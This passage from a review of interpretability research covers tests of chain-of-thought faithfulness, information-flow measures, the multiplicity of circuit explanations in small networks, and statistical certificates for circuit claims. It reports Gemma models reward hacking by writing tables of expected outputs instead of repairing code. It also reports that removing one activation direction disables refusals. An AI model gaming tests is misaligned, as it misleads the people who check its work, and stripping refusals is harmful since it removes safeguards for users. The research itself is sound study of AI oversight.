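Training on a contextual test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the unlearning test improved a contextual score in 47 of 55 (85%). The two kinds of faithfulness therefore usually rise together, which suggests they have something in common. Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning test is the more reliable target for training. The sizes of the gains support this, though the counts hardly do. On a set of science questions, training on the filler test raised the unlearning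 score about 83% as much as training on the unlearning test itself, while training on inserted mistakes raised it only about a fifth as much.

The contextual tests agreed less with one another, with improvements in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrase test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the text changes, while the other three reward it for changing its answer. A model could learn to react to every change, including harmless ones. Better measurement would not remove this conflict, because it follows from what the tests reward.

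The shared gains may overstate what the tests have in common, because the models also became more accurate on the science questions. The contextual tests mostly measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls, and that probability can fall further when the model starts out surer of its answer. Sun and colleagues also left out the hint test, because Young had found it so sensitive to the classifier, so their experiment doesn't show whether texts that matter more to the answer are also more likely to mention hints that influenced it.

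### Measuring the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, looked for measures that work without hints or other planted causes. On their account, information from the prompt P should reach the answer A through the chain of thought C rather than directly. They check whether C is enough to determine A, whether P adds anything once C is known, and whether A needs C.

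For the need for C, one of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without access to its reasoning text,

D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ).

A large value means that blocking the text changes the answer a lot. Another measure uses gradients to calculate what share of the answer's total sensitivity to small changes falls on the words of the reasoning text.

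To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language models used as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measure also favoured Qwen, as did a measure of how well another model could predict the answer from the text alone. The divergence above differed significantly between the models but favoured DeepSeek, so Jia and colleagues call it unreliable on its own as a measure of faithfulness. A similar divergence, computed by blocking the prompt instead of the text, was hard to interpret when the model was almost certain of its answer.

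With only two models to rank, a useless measure has an even chance of getting the order right. The standard for the right order was also how often each model mentions the hint, which is different from how much it needs its text. The model that mentions hints more often might need its text less, in which case the rejected divergence would be correct. But the gradient measure is also meant to measure need for the text, and it gave the opposite order. So at least one of the two measures that property poorly, or they define "need" differently.

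Jia and colleagues' training experiments give better evidence that the targets are related. They trained small Gemma models to repair code, with a reward for passing visible tests, and many of the models learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead. The researchers tried four ways of discouraging shortcuts from the prompt to the answer. Three of these made the reasoning text reveal the trick much more often and also reduced the gradient measure of the shortcut, while the fourth had neither effect.

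### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank think that most tests of this kind don't measure faithfulness. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), they argue that a faithful explanation must reflect the process inside the model, while the tests only compare the model's outputs before and after researchers edit an input or other text. Passing such a test shows *self-consistency*, meaning that the model's answers and explanations fit together. But a model could produce consistent answers and explanations through separate internal processes, so they consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

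*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* compares eight existing tests and a new one on 11 models and five tasks. For one Llama 2 model on one task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. The results varied partly because some tests examined explanations written after the answer and others examined reasoning written before it, but the tests of reasoning alone still ranged from 1% to 58%. On the same task, GPT-2 scored 0% on the filler, truncation and mistake tests, which require the model's answer to change, and 100% on the hint and paraphrase tests, which a model can pass by keeping its answer the same. GPT-2 mostly ignored the edits, so its passes are little evidence that its explanations were faithful.

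Their objection is strongest for explanations written after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it, so replacing it with dots changes the computation that produces the answer. This tests what causes the model's output, not merely whether two of its statements are consistent. Someone who holds the behavioural view could also say that faithfulness requires only self-consistency across enough interventions. The unlearning test and the gradient measures partly meet the objection because they alter or examine the inside of the model, but even they do not show that the steps in the text match the steps in the computation. Parcalabescu and Frank say the same of their own measure, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and they present it as a closer look at self-consistency.

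Their study also found considerable measurement error. When they repeated the existing tests three times on seven models, the results varied widely because the models wrote different explanations each time. Turning scores into verdicts can create further disagreement. To compare a graded test with a yes-or-no test, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) counted the top-scoring quarter of explanations as faithful. If the yes-or-no test passes 60% of the explanations, the two tests must disagree on at least 35% of them, whatever they measure.

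### Testing the tests on a known reason

Researchers can separate bad measurement from different targets if they know the model's reason in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, arranged this by editing what models know. In one edited model the capital of France is Berlin, and in another it is London. Both should answer "no" to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to one model and unfaithful to the other. A good test should give it the higher score when applied to the Berlin model, so they measured how often each test did this:

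D(F) = P( F scores u above v | u is more faithful than v ).

All seven tests examined often failed to beat random guessing, which would score ½, though graded scores did better than yes-or-no verdicts.

This is the most direct evidence that the tests measure faithfulness badly, because the comparison has a right answer. But it depends on the edits working. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. If a model had kept using its old knowledge, neither explanation would have been faithful.

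The filler test also measures something different, namely whether the answer depends on the text. Both explanations support the answer "no". If the Berlin model says "no" with either explanation, and still says "no" when dots replace it, the yes-or-no version of the test gives both explanations the same result. Even if the test measured dependence perfectly, it would not pick out the true reason.

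## Whether experiments can show which mechanism a network uses

Anyone who requires an explanation to match a network's algorithm assumes that the network has one algorithm and that experiments can identify it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests.

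### All the explanations of a small network

One of their networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation had to specify which neurons were used in the computation and which logic gate, such as AND or OR, each of them implemented.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network with the rest deleted. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A reading sets a cut-off for each neuron, so that activations above it count as 1 and those below it as 0, and the resulting values have to fit the gates. The circuits had 45,543 readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

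They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. When they tested these placements with interchange interventions, 159 were 100% accurate, including at least one for each algorithm.

Two explanations counted as conflicting only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, but described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A description of the network's behaviour would therefore not conflict with a description of its algorithm.

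When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the other search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

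A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. This is weak evidence about scale, because Méloux and colleagues could search only those layers, which had just three neurons each.

They conclude that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. Preferring the simplest one doesn't solve the problem, since using one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest either accepting several explanations if each helps people predict and control the network, or adopting stricter criteria that also consider the parts of the network an explanation leaves out.

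### The argument for a single explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's ur-explanation is unique. They rely on the *no miracles argument* from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were far from the truth. They argue that a network that predicts new cases well has likewise probably learned something true about the world. They apply the same argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the researcher claims, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

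This is a reasonable argument that there is some structure for an explanation to match. But its conclusion that only one explanation is right does not follow, because no step rules out two different explanations that succeed equally well. The problem is worse for the XOR network, where tens of thousands of explanations passed the tests and most of them conflict. If only one can be right, nearly all of them are wrong.

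Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their argument concerns new predictions, and that XOR has only four basic inputs, which leaves little to predict. They also require success under interventions, which the search for circuits did not include. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument only as strong as the interventions researchers have tried.

Every network has a unique explanation in one sense, which is the full record of its arithmetic on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this record is always available but rarely illuminating. They also say that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, including how much precision the reader needs. This is hard to reconcile with a single ideal explanation unless we first fix the level of detail.

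### Where the extra explanations come from

Many of the rival explanations remain only because the tests were too weak to separate them. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. In two of them, a neuron p in the second layer is 1 when the inputs a and b are equal, and a neuron q is 1 unless both inputs are 1. These two interpretations differ only in the output neuron, which computes "not p" in one and "q and not p" in the other.

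| Source of p and q | p | q | "not p" | "q and not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p from (0, 1), q from (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No ordinary input makes p and q both 0, so the two readings agree on every ordinary input. An interchange intervention can produce this combination (last row). The network's output would then be above or below the cut-off, so at least one reading would fail. The 24 readings fall into six groups of four that differ only in this way, so swaps could eliminate at least 18 of them.

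The six groups differ in where they put the cut-offs. The activation of q is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. A low cut-off therefore makes q a "not both" gate, and a high one makes it an "exactly one" gate. Both descriptions are correct, and we have to choose between them only if each neuron must be described as a yes-or-no gate. More swaps could show which differences later neurons respond to, but if they respond to all three levels, neither description is adequate.

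In other cases the network does contain more than one mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, similar to Wang and colleagues' model with two identical circuits. The network copies its input X into two places, A and B, and outputs "A or B". The usual test cannot distinguish the circuit {A} from the circuit {B}, and looking for the smallest circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. But if we set B to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit {A} still outputs 0. Once we include interventions on single components, only {A, B} matches the network perfectly, so it is the only complete explanation among the circuits considered.

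The level of description is a third source of multiple interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that one circuit can have several interpretations at different levels of abstraction, and argues that researchers must accept this to compare interpretations at all. These interpretations need not conflict, and Méloux and colleagues excluded them from their counts.

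The evidence from language models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative sets were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. The choice of test also mattered. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their values with those from other inputs, even though the neurons were the same.

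*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different components that did the same job, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices in the analysis and also obtained different circuits, but these were not functionally interchangeable. Two circuits for the same behaviour are therefore not necessarily versions of one mechanism.

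### Information distance

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask whether a finite number of trials can establish a single claim about a mechanism. They define a *certificate* as a rule for declaring a claim established. If the claim is false, the chance of ever declaring it established must be at most α, which they usually set at 5%, however long the experiment runs.

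The cost of a certificate depends on the *information distance*. This measures how much an average trial helps to distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false:

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL( Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′) ) ].

Here θ is the actual mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and a is a type of trial, such as recording one neuron after setting another. Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of the possible results, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and wₐ is the share of trials of type a. The minimum is reached at the θ′ that is hardest to distinguish from θ, and the maximum is reached at the best mix of trials.

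If D* is 0, the available trials cannot establish the claim, however many we run. If it is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3, so a distance of 0.01 means at least 300 trials. He and colleagues prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can get arbitrarily close to this minimum, in relative terms, as α becomes very small.

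They illustrate a distance of 0 with two small networks of noisy units, each either on or off. In the recurrent network, each of four units computes the parity of the other three, that is, whether an odd number of them are on. The units are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The input is the first unit's state, and the output is its state two steps later. The effects of the other units' starting states cancel out, so the output is a noisy copy of the input. The other network is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it and is right 69.7% of the time.

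To compare them, we can rescale each unit's accuracy p to 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Successive sources of noise then multiply:

recurrent network: 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155,

chain: 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155.

In both networks the output therefore equals the input about 57.8% of the time, so trials that set the input and read the output after two steps can't tell them apart, however many are run. After one step, however, the second unit of the chain is a noisy copy of the input, while the second unit of the recurrent network depends on three units. Recording that unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. Similarly, the lookup-table transcoder and the original XOR network gave identical outputs until someone swapped an internal value.

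This case is easy because there are only two candidate mechanisms and the experimenter knows both exactly. For a trained network, the hard part is usually listing the candidates.

### Certified claims about circuits

He and colleagues also applied the method to circuits. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 were 100% accurate. They then ran interchange interventions on every set of hidden units, counting a swap as successful if the output followed the source sequence. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so equally accurate networks had circuits of different sizes.

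They repeated this with attention heads on the indirect object identification task, using GPT-2 small and five models that differed only in their random starting point. GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five models needed two, and in each of them exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was sufficient. In contrast to the XOR results, this shows that a sufficiently narrow question can have a unique answer, although larger sets of heads also pass the test.

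Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task has 26 heads. The numbers differ because He and colleagues replace the heads' outputs only at the last word, with outputs from a prompt that repeats the other name. By then, earlier parts of the model have already computed which name is repeated. The three heads carry enough information to change the answer, but they don't perform the whole computation.

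He and colleagues studied larger models, using seven that were trained to follow instructions and had 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were indirect object identification, capitals of countries and multiple-choice questions. The researchers used a search to find candidate sets of heads and a pilot experiment to estimate how well those sets worked. Before testing their claims, they registered them in the form "some set of at most k heads succeeds more than 90% of the time", with thresholds from 50% to 98%, along with the predicted number of trials.

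He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. Every certified set also passed on a separate sample of prompts. They registered only claims that the pilot had already supported, so the results do not imply that 99% of published claims about circuits are true. The results do show that true claims of this kind can be established with a feasible number of trials. That number is usually predictable, since 89% of the certificates fell within the registered range.

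The number of trials needed to certify a claim depends mainly on how close the success rate is to the claim's threshold. The best three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded on 90.5% of swaps, and certifying that they exceeded 90% took a median of about 94,000 trials. In one of the retrained models, the best pair succeeded on 97.5%, and certification took only 391. Certificates also avoid a common error. If researchers test many sets on 100 prompts and report whether the best one passed, they have a 38% chance of accepting a claim that is false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, the chance is still 16%.

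It is harder to show that no smaller set would do. One successful set of three heads proves that three are enough, but proving that two are not enough requires evidence against every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials. He and colleagues certified all 118 negative claims they registered. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact size of the smallest set. For recalling capitals, the smallest set had two heads in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

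These certificates show that certain heads can carry the answer from one prompt to another. None of them establishes an algorithm, because they don't show how the model computed the answer or what each head contributes. Two researchers who disagree about those steps could both accept every certificate.

In five of the models, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction from the activations stops refusals for more than 90% of harmful requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of such requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it. Someone who wants to protect or disable refusals can likewise use this result without knowing how the model recognises a harmful request.

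### Fixing the interventions in advance

A certificate also needs an exact statement of the experiment to which it applies. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, requires researchers to declare the inputs, the interventions and the score before they start. The claim is then about the average

θ = E[ Y(X, I) ],

where X is an input and I an intervention, both drawn at random from the declared distributions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. This is close to Shanklin and colleagues' faithfulness specification, but it also covers changes inside the network.

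Researchers can check the results as often as they like and stop when the evidence is strong enough, because Asiaee's intervals account for repeated checks. They can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They then weight each result to correct for how much more often they tried that intervention than it would come up under the declared distribution, so the claim is still about that distribution.

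Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept only the 256 units, out of 512 in one layer, whose activity varied most. Asiaee made the same interchange interventions in both networks and checked whether their answers agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the answers agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify an agreement rate of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. Reporting that the simplified network is "99% faithful under interventions" would therefore greatly overstate how well it matches the original at the higher swap rate.

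Asiaee also tested circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Each restored at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name, and certifying this took 102 to 118 trials. The smallest circuit consists of the heads that copy the right name to the output, while He and colleagues' three heads are in earlier layers. Both certificates can be correct because they concern different interventions. As Asiaee says, the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not show that the quantity captures the network's causal structure.

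### From single claims to a complete account

A complete account of an algorithm is a much stronger claim than any of these. To certify one, researchers would need trials that distinguish the network from every network that reaches the same answers by different steps. They would also have to limit how the network may encode each variable, because unrestricted alignment maps can make almost any algorithm fit. Nobody has done this for a language model. The theory by He and colleagues gives how much testing is needed only after someone has specified the possible mechanisms and the available trials.

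Narrow claims can still rule out complete accounts. The certificate that no single head in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model carries the capital excludes any explanation in which one head does. Someone who holds the algorithmic view can therefore test the parts of an explanation that matter for their purpose without first showing that only one explanation is correct. An engineer who plans to remove some heads needs to know the effect of removing them, and may never need to settle whether a neuron means "not both" or "exactly one".
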